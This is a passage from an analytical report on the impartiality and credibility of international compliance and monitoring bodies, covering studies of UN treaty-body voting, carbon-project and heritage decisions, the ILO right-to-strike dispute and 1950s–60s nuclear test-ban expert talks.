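One study tested whether members' votes on a right varied with how well their own countries protect it. It found no reliable connection for most rights, including free speech, religion and women's rights. The exception was immigration and asylum, where members from countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, were more likely to side with the state in every version of the analysis.

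The effect was large. In the model limited to immigration cases, which covered 774 votes, the odds that an OECD member sided with the state were about 3.6 times those of another member, after allowing for the majority's vote and the state's human rights record. If another member had a 20 per cent chance of voting for the state, an OECD member would have had about a 48 per cent chance. The estimate is quite uncertain. Based on the paper's standard error, the odds could plausibly be anywhere from roughly two to seven times as high, and even that range may be too narrow if members influence one another's votes.

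Canada's attempt to deport a Pakistani Christian priest illustrates the pattern. The priest said he faced persecution for his faith, but the Canadian authorities did not believe him. Most of the committee found that deportation would violate his rights. Seven members disagreed because they thought he had not shown anything irregular or arbitrary in Canada's procedure. Six of the seven came from OECD countries, but none was Canadian.

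This is bias towards a kind of state. The study could hardly have found bias towards a member's own state, because members stay out of their own countries' cases. It may not be bias in the pejorative sense. Almost all the immigration complaints were against OECD countries, so a member who favours rich states would vote much like one who honestly takes a strict view of asylum law. Shikhelman treats both an honest legal belief and a wish for reappointment as possible explanations.

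In *Diversity and Decision-Making*, Shikhelman (2017) found that members' backgrounds had no significant influence on most issues. The strongest pattern was among Western members, who supported states from their own region in immigration cases. She also found that members who came from government or diplomacy were less likely than others to side with states.

That last finding is a reason to doubt that government experience makes a member lenient, which complicates the case for barring officials from committees. People who have written excuses for a ministry may be good at recognising them. But the finding is much weaker evidence about members who still work for a government, because her category included former politicians. A government career that ended before joining the committee is different from the position of Vera Holm, whose minister still decides her next promotion.

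Some results are less stable. Members from countries with independent courts seemed more favourable to states in one analysis of fair-trial cases and less favourable in another. OECD members tended to support states whatever the subject, but this tendency disappeared in some versions of the analysis that allowed for each member's individual habits. Any average over these votes also depends heavily on who complained, because seven countries, led by Jamaica with 56 decisions and Belarus with 45, accounted for 42 per cent of the total.

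Shikhelman, in *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee*, concluded that members' votes show geographical and political patterns, but that these usually do not change the committee's decisions, which "should be generally regarded as unbiased". Nearly two-thirds of the 571 decisions had no separate opinion, and five or more members wrote separately in fewer than 4 per cent.

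High agreement among members may mean that no one influenced the decision to favour a state, or that the influence came before the vote. One member, the rapporteur, prepares a draft with UN staff, and a working group of five discusses complaints before the full committee sees them. Shikhelman suggests that members may be inclined to accept the draft. If a rapporteur slanted a draft to favour a friendly government and every member signed it, a study of votes would find no sign of bias.

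### One biased vote among 3, 10 and 18

How much harm one biased member can do depends on the committee's size and voting rule. Suppose Norland is accused of a breach, and one member will vote for Norland whatever the evidence, while the others decide honestly and independently. Her vote decides the result only when the others fall exactly one vote short of a finding of breach.

On a panel of three, a member's vote decides the outcome when her two colleagues disagree. If the case is finely balanced, so that each colleague has a 50 per cent chance of finding a breach, they disagree half the time. If the evidence is fairly strong and each has an 80 per cent chance, they disagree 32 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2, doubled because either could be the one who finds no breach). The same reasoning gives the figures for larger bodies.

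| Body | Votes needed for a finding | Chance that her vote decides a balanced case | Chance that her vote decides a fairly clear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, simple majority | 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 10 members, simple majority | 6 | 25% | 7% |
| 10 members, three-quarters majority | 8 | 7% | 30% |
| 18 members, simple majority | 10 | 19% | 0.8% |

When a committee decides by simple majority, a biased vote has less effect the more members there are, and almost none in a fairly clear case before 18 people. The Human Rights Committee decides by majority and finds against states most of the time, which partly explains why its members' leanings seldom change the result.

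A three-quarters majority rule removes most of the protection that a larger committee gives against a biased member. In a fairly clear case, one biased member among ten has nearly as much power as one among three, because the honest members will often cast seven votes for a finding, one short of the eight needed. The Kyoto branches require eight votes when all ten members vote.

The rule also makes a friendly member more damaging than a hostile one. An honest tenth member would have supported the finding 80 per cent of the time, so replacing her with a friend of Norland changes the result in about 24 per cent of these cases, compared with 6 per cent for an enemy.

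A larger committee dilutes one member's bias, but not a leaning that half its members share. About half the Human Rights Committee's members in the period Shikhelman studied came from OECD countries. The seven dissenters in the Canadian case lost, but they would have blocked the finding if the committee had needed a three-quarters majority, even with all 18 members voting.

In practice, members do not decide independently. *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* points out that judges form coalitions and influence one another as they deliberate, so one committed national judge may win over the rest of the court. It also notes that professional staff can significantly affect decisions in some courts, which gives power to whoever controls the staff. A committee's large size is therefore much better protection against a biased vote than against a persuasive colleague or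 a slanted draft.

### When members award something valuable

The evidence of favouritism looks stronger for bodies that give countries something they want. The Clean Development Mechanism let developers of emission-cutting projects in developing countries earn credits and sell them. Its executive board, whose members served in a personal capacity, approved the projects and the methods for calculating how much each would reduce emissions.

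Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2009), in *What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects*, reasoned that the large sums of money at stake might influence supposedly technical decisions. They ran statistical tests on about 250 methodologies and 1,000 projects. The working-paper version, *UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects in developing countries* (2008), reports that both formal quality and politics mattered, and that a project was more likely to be approved if a country concerned had a member on the board.

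Unlike the studies of judges, this one looked at final decisions. It suggests that members' nationalities affected the board's decisions, which is more serious than a few predictable dissents. The political influence was clearest in decisions on individual projects, which were far less transparent than those on methodologies. This is consistent with the idea that members find it harder to do favours when they must explain them in public.

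There are other possible explanations besides favouritism. A country with a busy carbon-project industry is likely both to want a seat on the board and to have consultants who know how to write a successful application. A board member could also have helped applicants at home understand what the board expected, which would improve their projects without biasing the board's decisions. Legal culture seems an unlikely explanation, because the board mostly had to decide whether a project met technical criteria. Ideally, a study would compare projects of equal quality from the same country before, during and after its time on the board.

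In *Making an administrative trustee agent*, Gehring (2009) describes the same board as having far-reaching autonomy and operating like an independent regulatory agency. Both accounts can be true, because governments as a group may refrain from interfering with a board while its individual members still favour projects from their own countries.

The World Heritage Committee, which is made up of states, decides which sites nominated by governments join the World Heritage List. Listing brings prestige and often tourists. In *Toward a political economy of World Heritage*, Bertacchini and Saccone (2012) combined data on countries over time with data on individual nominations. They found that selection was subject to rent-seeking, meaning that those involved used their position to obtain benefits, and attributed this to experts as well as states.

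In *The politicization of UNESCO World Heritage decision making* (2016), Bertacchini, Liuzza and colleagues investigated whether political influence and national strategic interests drove the selection of sites. Bertacchini concludes in a summary of the results that deliberations have become about as politicised as those of other international forums. But members were less likely to speak in support of a site if they were culturally close to the nominating country or had been its colony.

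A supportive speech is weaker evidence than a vote, because diplomats lose nothing by praising a cathedral, particularly if they know the site will be approved anyway. Selection effects may also make a committee seat look more valuable than it is, since a government with a capable heritage ministry could be good at both preparing nominations and winning elections to the committee.

### Bodies of states and bodies of individuals

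The other bodies make it harder to conclude, from a comparison of the World Heritage Committee and the Human Rights Committee, that individuals are fairer than states.

| Body | Who sits | Main pattern | Effect on final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Individuals, sometimes including judges ad hoc | Judges favour the states that appoint them | Limited where both sides have a judge |
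| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals, one from each state | Own-state preference, reversed among judges from former socialist countries | Unclear |
| Human Rights Committee | Individuals | Members from rich countries favour states in immigration cases | Usually none |
| Carbon-project board | Individuals | Members' countries do better | Apparently some |
| World Heritage Committee | States | Political interests influence selection | Probably some |

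The carbon-project board's members served as individuals, but the board still seems to have favoured their countries. Unlike the Human Rights Committee, it handed out valuable credits and made many of its decisions with little transparency, and there may be other differences. Either of these two could matter more than the members' formal status. The World Heritage Committee differs from the Human Rights Committee in both its members' status and its task, so comparing the two committees cannot separate the effects of status and task.

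A controlled test would need a body that switched from state representatives to individuals while its work stayed the same, or two similar bodies randomly assigned different membership rules. Governments do not choose these rules at random. They tend to keep seats for themselves where money is involved, as on the climate finance bodies, and members of any kind would probably feel most pressure there. The European Court's 2010 change comes closest to a controlled test, but it altered the judges' prospects of reappointment, and they served as individuals both before and after it.

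Which of these bodies a compliance committee resembles therefore depends on what it is deciding. The Human Rights Committee is a reasonable guide when the question is whether Norland broke a limit, because Norland's friends gain little from a favourable answer. If the committee is deciding whether Norland may resume selling carbon credits, or how much help it should get, the carbon-project board is the better comparison, and a member with ties to Norland deserves closer attention.

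## Why governments accept or reject a committee's findings

A government can dismiss a committee's findings if it doubts that the members are impartial, even when they are. Ministries judge a committee by what they know of its members and its past work, and by how much it asks of them. Few consult studies of voting records before they reply.

A finding is credible if the people who must act on it believe it. These are usually officials in the country under review, the other parties at the conference, and any donors who may have to pay for a remedy. Credibility differs from accuracy, because officials may believe a mistaken finding or dismiss a correct one. It also differs from compliance. Norland's environment ministry may accept that the country imported too much refrigerant while its finance ministry refuses to pay for more customs officers. Or the whole government may think the finding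 is wrong and comply anyway to protect its aid.

In *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*, Fitzmaurice distinguishes authority that people accept as justified from authority that is objectively justified. A membership rule can improve one without the other. For example, a strict recusal rule may make findings fairer without governments noticing. Governments may also be impressed by a famous chair who does not improve the findings.

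### The argument for independent experts

Supporters of members who serve in a personal capacity often argue that independent experts make findings credible. Their argument depends on four premises:

- Experts reach more accurate findings than government representatives do.
- No government steers the experts.
- Governments can see that the experts are competent and independent.
- A government that trusts the experts will accept what they find.

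The argument fails if any of these claims is false. A scrupulous committee will not persuade anyone if it looks partisan, and governments may still reject a trusted committee's conclusions for other reasons.

### Reviews by governments and by experts

Two UN procedures examine the same countries on much the same human rights obligations, so they can be compared fairly directly. Expert committees known as treaty bodies review a state's report and adopt recommendations by consensus. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments review each other every four years, and each recommendation carries the name of the country that made it. States have no legal duty to follow the recommendations from either procedure.

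In *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, Carraro (2019) used an online survey and 40 interviews to ask participants how well the two procedures work. She asked diplomats about the review by governments, in which they act as both reviewers and reviewed. She asked committee members, and the diplomats who appear before them, about the treaty bodies. The table gives the approximate share who thought each procedure achieved a goal "to a large extent" or "completely".

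| Goal | Review by governments | Review by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Putting public pressure on states | A majority | Over a third |
| Helping states learn | Over 40% | A narrow majority |
| Giving an accurate overview of a state's record | Half | About three-quarters |
| Making feasible recommendations | Just over half | About two-thirds |

The experts' clearest advantage over the governments was accuracy. Interviewees said that some governments made recommendations for political reasons or knew little about the country under review. One suggested removing the country names from the governments' reports on Finland and China and asking readers which country respected human rights more. This interviewee expected readers to answer incorrectly from those reports but correctly from the experts' reports. Nobody seems to have run this test, though it would be cheap and informative.

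These opinions support the premise about accuracy, but some respondents were assessing their own work. Carraro separates committee members from diplomats on one question, whether the treaty bodies' recommendations are feasible. About 77 per cent of members thought they were, to a large extent or completely, compared with 53 per cent of diplomats. The percentages fit a sample of 43 members and 30 diplomats, so chance may account for some of the gap. The diplomats' answers matter more for credibility because their governments have to act on the recommendations. If members rated accuracy as generously as feasibility, the experts' lead in the table is too large.

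Governments were better than experts at applying pressure. One interviewee said a state can more easily reject a recommendation from an expert than one from Germany or the United States. Another said that governments with little commitment to human rights treat the expert review as an academic exercise and forget it once they leave the room. North Korea accepted no recommendations in its first review by other governments, but more than a hundred in its second.

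Accepting a recommendation may not commit a government to much. Of the 46,584 recommendations that governments made to each other up to May 2016, only 34 per cent called for specific action. The experts' recommendations were more detailed, but interviewees complained that they were often unrealistic.

Carraro concludes that the treaty bodies are most useful to governments that already want to improve, while pressure from other governments is more effective with reluctant ones. This supports having experts make the findings and governments follow up on them.

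Pressure also varies among reviews conducted by governments. FASoS Research's *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'* describes a study in which Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen compared five such reviews, again using a survey and interviews. The participants' expertise did not explain why some reviews produced more pressure than others. Sending better-qualified officials may therefore improve the analysis without increasing the pressure on governments to comply.

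### What governments can see

Carraro's *The United Nations Treaty Bodies and Universal Periodic Review* starts from the premise that most people consider the absence of politicisation essential to a human rights body's credibility. Treaty body experts are only partly free of government influence. Studies have found some bias in how they vote, although it seldom changed the Human Rights Committee's decisions. Participants also perceive some politics in the treaty bodies, but much less than in the Universal Periodic Review, which governments conduct.

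Governments cannot watch a committee deliberate, so they look for outward signs of good judgement, such as consistency. In 2014 the UN Committee against Torture told Sweden that it should be able to prosecute torture no matter how long ago it took place. A few years later the Human Rights Committee recommended a time limit that reflected the gravity of the crime. Competent lawyers can disagree about time limits, so neither recommendation suggests bias, but a Swedish official who received both might reasonably question how much authority the experts had.

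Carraro's *When Recommendations Collide* discusses the Swedish case and draws on 22 interviews with diplomats, committee members, UN staff and NGO workers. Contradictory recommendations did more damage to expert committees than to the review by governments, because people expect governments to disagree but experts to be consistent. Ten committees with little coordination will sometimes fail to meet that higher standard. States also used contradictions to choose the advice they preferred, especially on disputed subjects such as abortion, or to cast doubt on the committees. Carraro suggests a shared database of recommendations, which would at least let a committee check what the others have already told a country.

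Expert status does not prevent accusations of bias. In 2003 Israel called a decision of the racial discrimination committee politicised, and in 2008 China's foreign ministry accused some members of the Committee against Torture of prejudice after a critical report. Such accusations are weak evidence of bias, because a government that dislikes a finding has a motive to make them and loses little by doing so. They are also hard to answer, because a general charge of prejudice gives a committee nothing specific to investigate. The Kyoto committee could check Croatia's objection because it concerned one man's role in one delegation.

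Other governments may believe a finding even if the accused government rejects it. Their opinion matters most when the conference has to decide how to respond. A committee that publishes its evidence lets them judge the accusation for themselves.

### Political judgement in Kyoto's review teams

The Kyoto Protocol's negotiators went further than most in trying to take politics out of compliance. They wrote detailed rules, limited governments' involvement and relied heavily on experts. Huggins argues that this approach only partly worked in the first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, because the expert review teams took over much of the facilitative branch's work.

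The way cases reached the committee helps explain how this happened. A review team that found a problem in a country's emissions inventory first gave the country a chance to correct it. The problem went to the committee only if it remained unresolved and concerned a mandatory requirement. The reviewers therefore had to decide how hard to press and whether a partial correction was good enough. Training in chemistry could help them judge whether an emissions estimate was wrong by 5 per cent, but not how patient to be with a struggling ministry.

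The facilitative branch could have made such judgements under rules that protected the country concerned. Each review team was small and temporary, so two countries with the same problem could receive different treatment. Huggins's criticism doesn't depend on any reviewer being biased or taking instructions. Independent reviewers can still make political choices, and those choices are harder to see when the procedure labels their work technical.

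This criticism can understate the advantages of informal help. A reviewer who shows a ministry how to correct a calculation may save everyone a year of proceedings, and the ministry will probably trust the reviewer more. The other parties have less reason for confidence because they did not see the exchange. Huggins accepts that review teams may keep a large role in the climate treaties, and if they do, she wants procedural safeguards that fit both the political and the technical parts of their work.

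### "Great weight" at the International Court of Justice

Courts also have to decide how far to trust expert committees, and unlike most governments, they publish their reasons. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on Guinea's complaint that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had unlawfully detained and expelled a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. The case depended partly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Human Rights Committee supervises.

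In Diallo's case, the International Court of Justice held that it should give "great weight" to the committee's interpretation of the covenant, a passage it quoted again in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). It described the committee as an independent body that existed specifically to supervise the treaty, and it wanted the law to be clear and consistent for individuals and states. But it added that it was "in no way obliged" to follow the committee. It did not have to choose between the committee's view and its own in Diallo's case, because the committee's view supported its reading.

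In Qatar v. United Arab Emirates (2021), the International Court of Justice disagreed with the committee that supervises the convention against racial discrimination. The Emirates had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017 and ordered Qataris to leave. Qatar argued that this violated the convention, which covers discrimination based on "national origin". The committee had taken the position that treating people differently because of their citizenship could amount to racial discrimination. The Court concluded that the convention did not cover differences based on current nationality, and it dismissed the case without deciding whether the Emirates had treated Qataris fairly.

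The Court based its reasoning on the treaty. It explained that national origin is a person's tie to a national or ethnic group from birth, while nationality is a legal status that can change during a lifetime. The convention also expressly lets states distinguish between citizens and non-citizens, which would make little sense if every such distinction were suspect. The convention's purpose and drafting history supported the same reading. The Court said it had carefully considered the committee's position, and it did not question the members' independence or competence.

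The two judgments are consistent if "great weight" means that the Court takes a committee's view seriously but can reject it for a better argument. A government that wants to reject an expert committee's reading before the Court now has to give legal reasons. A lawyer might still object that this interpretation gives the phrase little force, since the Court followed the committee when they agreed and departed from it when they did not.

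The judgments are about what a treaty means, which is only part of what most compliance committees decide. They are less useful for deciding whether to believe a committee that says Norland's consumption figures are wrong.

### The Aarhus committee and the European Union

Requiring governments to endorse experts' findings is a harder test of the premise that trust leads to acceptance. The Aarhus committee submits its findings to the meeting of the parties, which endorsed every finding of non-compliance until 2017.

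The exception began with a complaint by ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, in 2008. Anyone challenging an EU institution's decision in the EU's courts generally has to show that it concerns them directly and individually. Environmental groups can rarely show this, since pollution tends to affect everyone in an area. An EU regulation let such groups ask an institution to reconsider a decision, but only one that dealt with an individual case. In March 2017 the committee found that the EU was failing to give the public the access to justice that the convention requires.

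The European Commission wanted the EU to reject the finding. The member states preferred a softer response, and when the parties met in Montenegro that September, the EU asked them to "take note" of the finding instead of endorsing it. The EU's objection was mainly constitutional. Its political institutions could not tell its courts how to interpret the EU treaties, and it thought the committee had not properly understood this. Other parties and NGOs opposed the weaker wording. The EU and its member states made up more than half of the parties, so the others could not realistically outvote them, and the meeting postponed the decision until 2021.

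While the finding remained pending, the member states asked the Commission in 2018 to study the options and then to propose legislation. The EU amended its regulation in October 2021, allowing environmental groups to request reviews of more general measures and giving some other members of the public a similar right. Later that month the parties endorsed the finding, this time with the EU's support. But at the same meeting they postponed a decision on another finding against the EU, which concerned the public's ability to challenge state aid decisions.

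When the EU refused to endorse the committee's finding in 2017, it disputed the legal conclusions, and accepting them would have required a change in EU law. The refusal does not seem to have come from doubts about the members' credibility. A committee with different members would probably have met the same resistance unless it had reached a different result. The EU also did much of what the committee wanted before it agreed to endorse the finding, so a party can act on a finding it has not endorsed.

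Requiring endorsement gave a powerful party four years to adjust, which may have made the reform easier to accept. But a small country without a bloc of votes would be unlikely to get as much time. Letting the committee adopt its own findings, as the Paris committee does, would avoid this inequality and still let the parties decide what should follow.

### Two committees at the International Labour Organization

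At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, experts review cases first, followed by political representatives. The Committee of Experts, which dates from 1926, has 20 members who serve in an individual capacity. They examine governments' reports, along with information from trade unions and employers' associations, and publish "observations" on serious problems. The Committee on Standards, made up of government, employer and worker delegates, then chooses some of these cases to discuss at the annual labour conference.

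The arrangement is close to the division of labour that Carraro's results suggest, in which experts prepare a finding and political delegates add pressure. It depends on whether the delegates are willing to work from what the experts write.

Willingness to accept the findings of the ILO's Committee of Experts broke down over the right to strike. ILO Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. The committee suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that the convention covered strikes. Employers' delegates had been challenging this reading since 1989. They also denied that the experts had the authority to interpret the convention.

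In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases involving the right to strike, and the two sides could not agree on a list of cases. So the Committee on Standards discussed no cases of non-compliance that year, not even those unrelated to strikes. It has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions ever since. In 2013 the employers asked for a notice in the experts' reports stating that the experts' views were neither authoritative nor binding.

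The employers' best argument was that the experts lacked the authority to interpret conventions. The ILO's constitution gives disputes over interpretation to the International Court of Justice, and the employers said the experts' terms of reference did not include interpretation. However, no one can judge whether a government complies with a convention without some view of what it means. If the experts could not comment on any disputed wording, they would have little left to examine.

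Workers' representatives asked the ILO's Governing Body in 2023 to send the question to the Court. According to The Geneva Observer's *Showdown between Workers and Employers at the ILO*, 36 governments supported them, while employers accused the ILO of partiality. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) wanted the labour conference to settle the matter through negotiation, although negotiations had by then failed for more than a decade. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the IOE argued that the referral undermined the conference's authority and let outside bodies introduce rules that the drafters had not intended.

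On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It started with the text, which lets workers' organisations organise their "activities", a word broad enough to include strikes. The supervisory bodies had long held the same view, but their statements could not by themselves show that the states bound by the convention agreed on its meaning. A significant majority of those states had accepted the bodies' view, but several had clearly opposed it, so the Court found no such agreement. It still gave the statements "great weight" as a supplementary aid to interpretation, and they confirmed the conclusion it had already reached.

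The objecting governments prevented the experts' interpretation from counting as an agreement among the parties, but they could not make the Court disregard it.

The International Court of Justice has given weight to the views of bodies other than committees of independent experts. These included the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association, whose 18 members serve in an individual capacity but come in equal numbers from the Governing Body's government, employer and worker groups. The Court acknowledged that the ILO's bodies differ from the expert committees in its earlier cases, but reasoned that they do a similar job. Independence may therefore matter less to the Court than it seemed to in 2010. When bodies with different kinds of members agree for decades, their shared opinion is arguably more persuasive than the same opinion from one committee, because a shared bias is a less likely explanation.

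The opinion leaves much of the dispute open. The Court did not define the scope of the right to strike or the conditions for exercising it. It also did not rule on whether the Committee of Experts may interpret conventions, because the Governing Body had dropped that question before the referral. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* interprets the opinion as supporting the weight of the ILO committees' views. Pradhan's *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (2026) agrees with the outcome but criticises the Court's reasoning, focusing on state consent.

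Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the World Court's opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the argument. The ILO's Governing Body was due to consider its next steps in November 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

The employers stopped the Committee on Standards from working by withholding agreement on a list of cases, without having to persuade anyone that the experts were wrong. A rule that automatically sent the most serious cases forward would have kept the rest of the committee's work going while the Court decided what the convention meant.

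## Experts from rival states in arms control

Rival states compete strategically and do not trust each other's declarations. Each wants its own specialists to check the facts but wants to keep the other's specialists away from its secrets, for fear that technical discussions will help the other build better weapons. Workers and employers at the International Labour Organization also distrusted each other, but they did not have this fear. Arms control is the main record of how rival states have tried to share technical judgement, and people who draft AI treaties have begun to borrow from it.

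### The Conference of Experts

In the 1950s the American government wanted a working detection system before it would agree to stop testing nuclear weapons, while the Soviet government wanted a test ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to detect tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May.

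Four Western and four Eastern countries took part in the Conference of Experts in Geneva that July and August, and governments chose all the scientists. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how the American team reflected Washington's disagreement over a test ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that he did not expect the team to need political guidance. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the Soviet delegation included a high-ranking diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

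The Soviet scientists seem to have had less freedom to act without instructions than their Western counterparts. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, Scoville recalls that they asked for a day's delay, "obviously to obtain instructions", before accepting a purely technical agenda. They then spent several weeks holding up a decision on using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, apparently for the same reason. Scoville wrote from the Western side, so he was better placed to notice Soviet instructions than to question Western ones.

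Even so, evidence could persuade experts from a rival state. The Soviet delegation calculated from theory how far away a listening post could pick up the sound of an explosion. Three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and found much shorter ranges, which the Soviet side accepted with small changes.

Underground tests were harder to identify, because earthquakes also produce seismic waves and the delegates had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested 160 to 170 posts on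 land to identify the same share of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides accepted his plan. The compromise depended on how small a secret test governments were willing to risk missing, which seismologists could not decide for them.

The experts agreed that a control system was feasible, and diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October. But the experts had not agreed on who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted one for every suspicious event that the posts could not identify. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with each member holding a veto.

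Each side also learned something about the other's intentions at the meeting. Many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union wanted a system it could cheat. By the end, every Western representative who discussed the matter with Scoville had dropped that idea. Soviet scientists had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton tests, which would have been odd if their government planned to hide some.

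### One set of data, two answers

The agreement lasted only a few months. New data from American underground tests in October 1958 led American seismologists to conclude that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider this finding, but in November 1959 they sent their specialists back to Geneva for a second round. The American government had told its scientists to update the estimates, while the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, wanted to preserve the 1958 report, which he treated as binding.

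Much of the argument concerned how strong a seismic signal an explosion produces. The two delegations fitted different formulas to the tests, where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the explosive yield in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 22-kiloton explosion, the size of the largest test in dispute, the formulas give almost the same magnitude, 4.99 and 5.09. They differ more for one kiloton, giving 3.65 and 4.2, because Soviet scientists had left out the data for the smaller explosions. The omission mattered most at low yields because weaker signals are harder to distinguish from earthquakes, which are more common at lower magnitudes. The American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet scientists first estimated 7,400 and finally 3,000.

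The experts also argued over which seismic readings to count. The Soviet side excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, and the American mathematician John Tukey accused them of distorting the numbers. The exclusion had some physical basis, since the structure of the upper mantle weakens seismic waves at roughly those distances. Soviet scientists eventually accepted the physics behind the theory that a huge underground cavity could muffle an explosion up to 300-fold, but they doubted that anyone could do it in practice.

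The conference ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements. Barth concludes that each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality". This pattern is far stronger than the own-state bias researchers have found among international judges. But Barth found no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Views on the ban itself did not explain the split either. Hans Bethe supported a test ban and Albert Latter opposed one, but both defended the cavity theory.

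Later measurements did not support either delegation's figures. A 1981 formula cited by Richards and Zavales gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion at the Nevada test site, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures. For the main Soviet site, a 1992 formula gives 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. The magnitude scales may not match perfectly. In 1959 the American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s the number was clearly close to zero.

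A panel drawn from either country alone would have agreed easily on a wrong estimate. The mixed group exposed the assumptions behind each estimate but had no way to choose between them. More tests under jointly agreed conditions would probably have helped more than further debate.

### Who would run the control posts

Diplomats had meanwhile begun to argue about staff. The Soviet plan of December 1958, which the US State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva* reproduces in full, gave each post up to 30 specialists, nearly all of them nationals of the host country. Each side would add one or two controllers, and the chief controller at a post on one side's territory would come from the other side.

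Those few foreigners could have sealed the instruments, watched staff remove the records and supervised how the post used its equipment. The host country's chief of post and the chief controller would both have signed each report, and a chief controller who disagreed would have had to write his dissent into it. But staff could have used only the instruments the post had been given. The founder states would also have had to agree on every important decision of the commission above the posts, so the Soviet Union could have stopped it from even declaring an event suspicious.

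The Western governments wanted international staff. For posts in countries without nuclear weapons, they proposed drawing staff in equal thirds from the United States and Britain, the Soviet Union, and neutral countries, according to *Deadlock at Geneva* (The Press, 1959). Soviet negotiators asked how they could be sure that such staff would not falsely accuse their country or cover up for the West. They wanted local staff even in India, Sweden and Mexico. In Hansard (1959), the record of the British Parliament, a minister regretted that the Soviet proposals would exclude neutral nationals from the posts altogether.

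The Soviet objection had some basis. In 1959 few seismologists were independent of both blocs, and an expert from a neutral country could still favor one side. But staffing every post with locals would have let a potential violator control the evidence. During the 1958 talks, Western experts had pointed out that at most stations, someone could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

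By 1961 the dispute extended to who would head the proposed organisation. The Soviet Union had accepted a single impartial administrator, but on 21 March it proposed replacing him with a three-member council, with one member each from the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries. The council could act only if all three agreed. A memorandum in the US State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* said this would nullify independent inspection, and warned that the same arrangement would make controls on general disarmament unreliable.

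Khrushchev called the formula "a basic Soviet position and not negotiable" when he met President Kennedy in Vienna. According to Time's *The Three Horses*, he freely admitted that the idea came from his anger at the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, over the Congo. The dispute about who should judge seismic evidence had become part of a dispute about whether any international official could be neutral.

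Western governments did not entirely trust neutrals either. Their draft treaty of August 1962 proposed a scientific commission with four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members, but limited its role to setting standards and running the system. When eight neutral states suggested that the whole commission should decide which events to inspect, the West refused. The draft did allow each country to run many of its own monitoring stations, which brought it closer to the Soviet position.

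Six scientists, three American and three Soviet, proposed sealed automatic stations to get round the staffing problem. The Soviet government liked these "black boxes" but would accept only three on its territory, while American officials thought they might need seven. Kennedy also wanted to allow eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev two or three.

In the end, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the question by creating no control organisation. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and allowed underground tests. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the American government had wanted in 1963, without any control posts.

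### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring. No treaty was in sight, and the group had no mandate to negotiate one. It could only study how countries might exchange and analyse seismic data, which it did for 20 years.

Governments again appointed the experts. Norway's foreign ministry, for instance, asked the research centre NORSAR to name two, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. By 1984 members came from 30 states, among them the United States, the Soviet Union and both Germanys, with China as an observer. The chairman was always a Swede and the scientific secretary a Norwegian. Experts wrote papers alone or with foreign colleagues, and the secretary combined them into a report.

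Any member could hold up the common text, because the group worked by consensus. The group limited this problem by separating what everyone accepted from what only some countries believed. Members unanimously adopted the main text and technical instructions of the third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984), while other appendices summarised national studies and reflected the views of individual countries. The delegates of 1959 had also attached national statements to their report, but those statements contained most of its substance.

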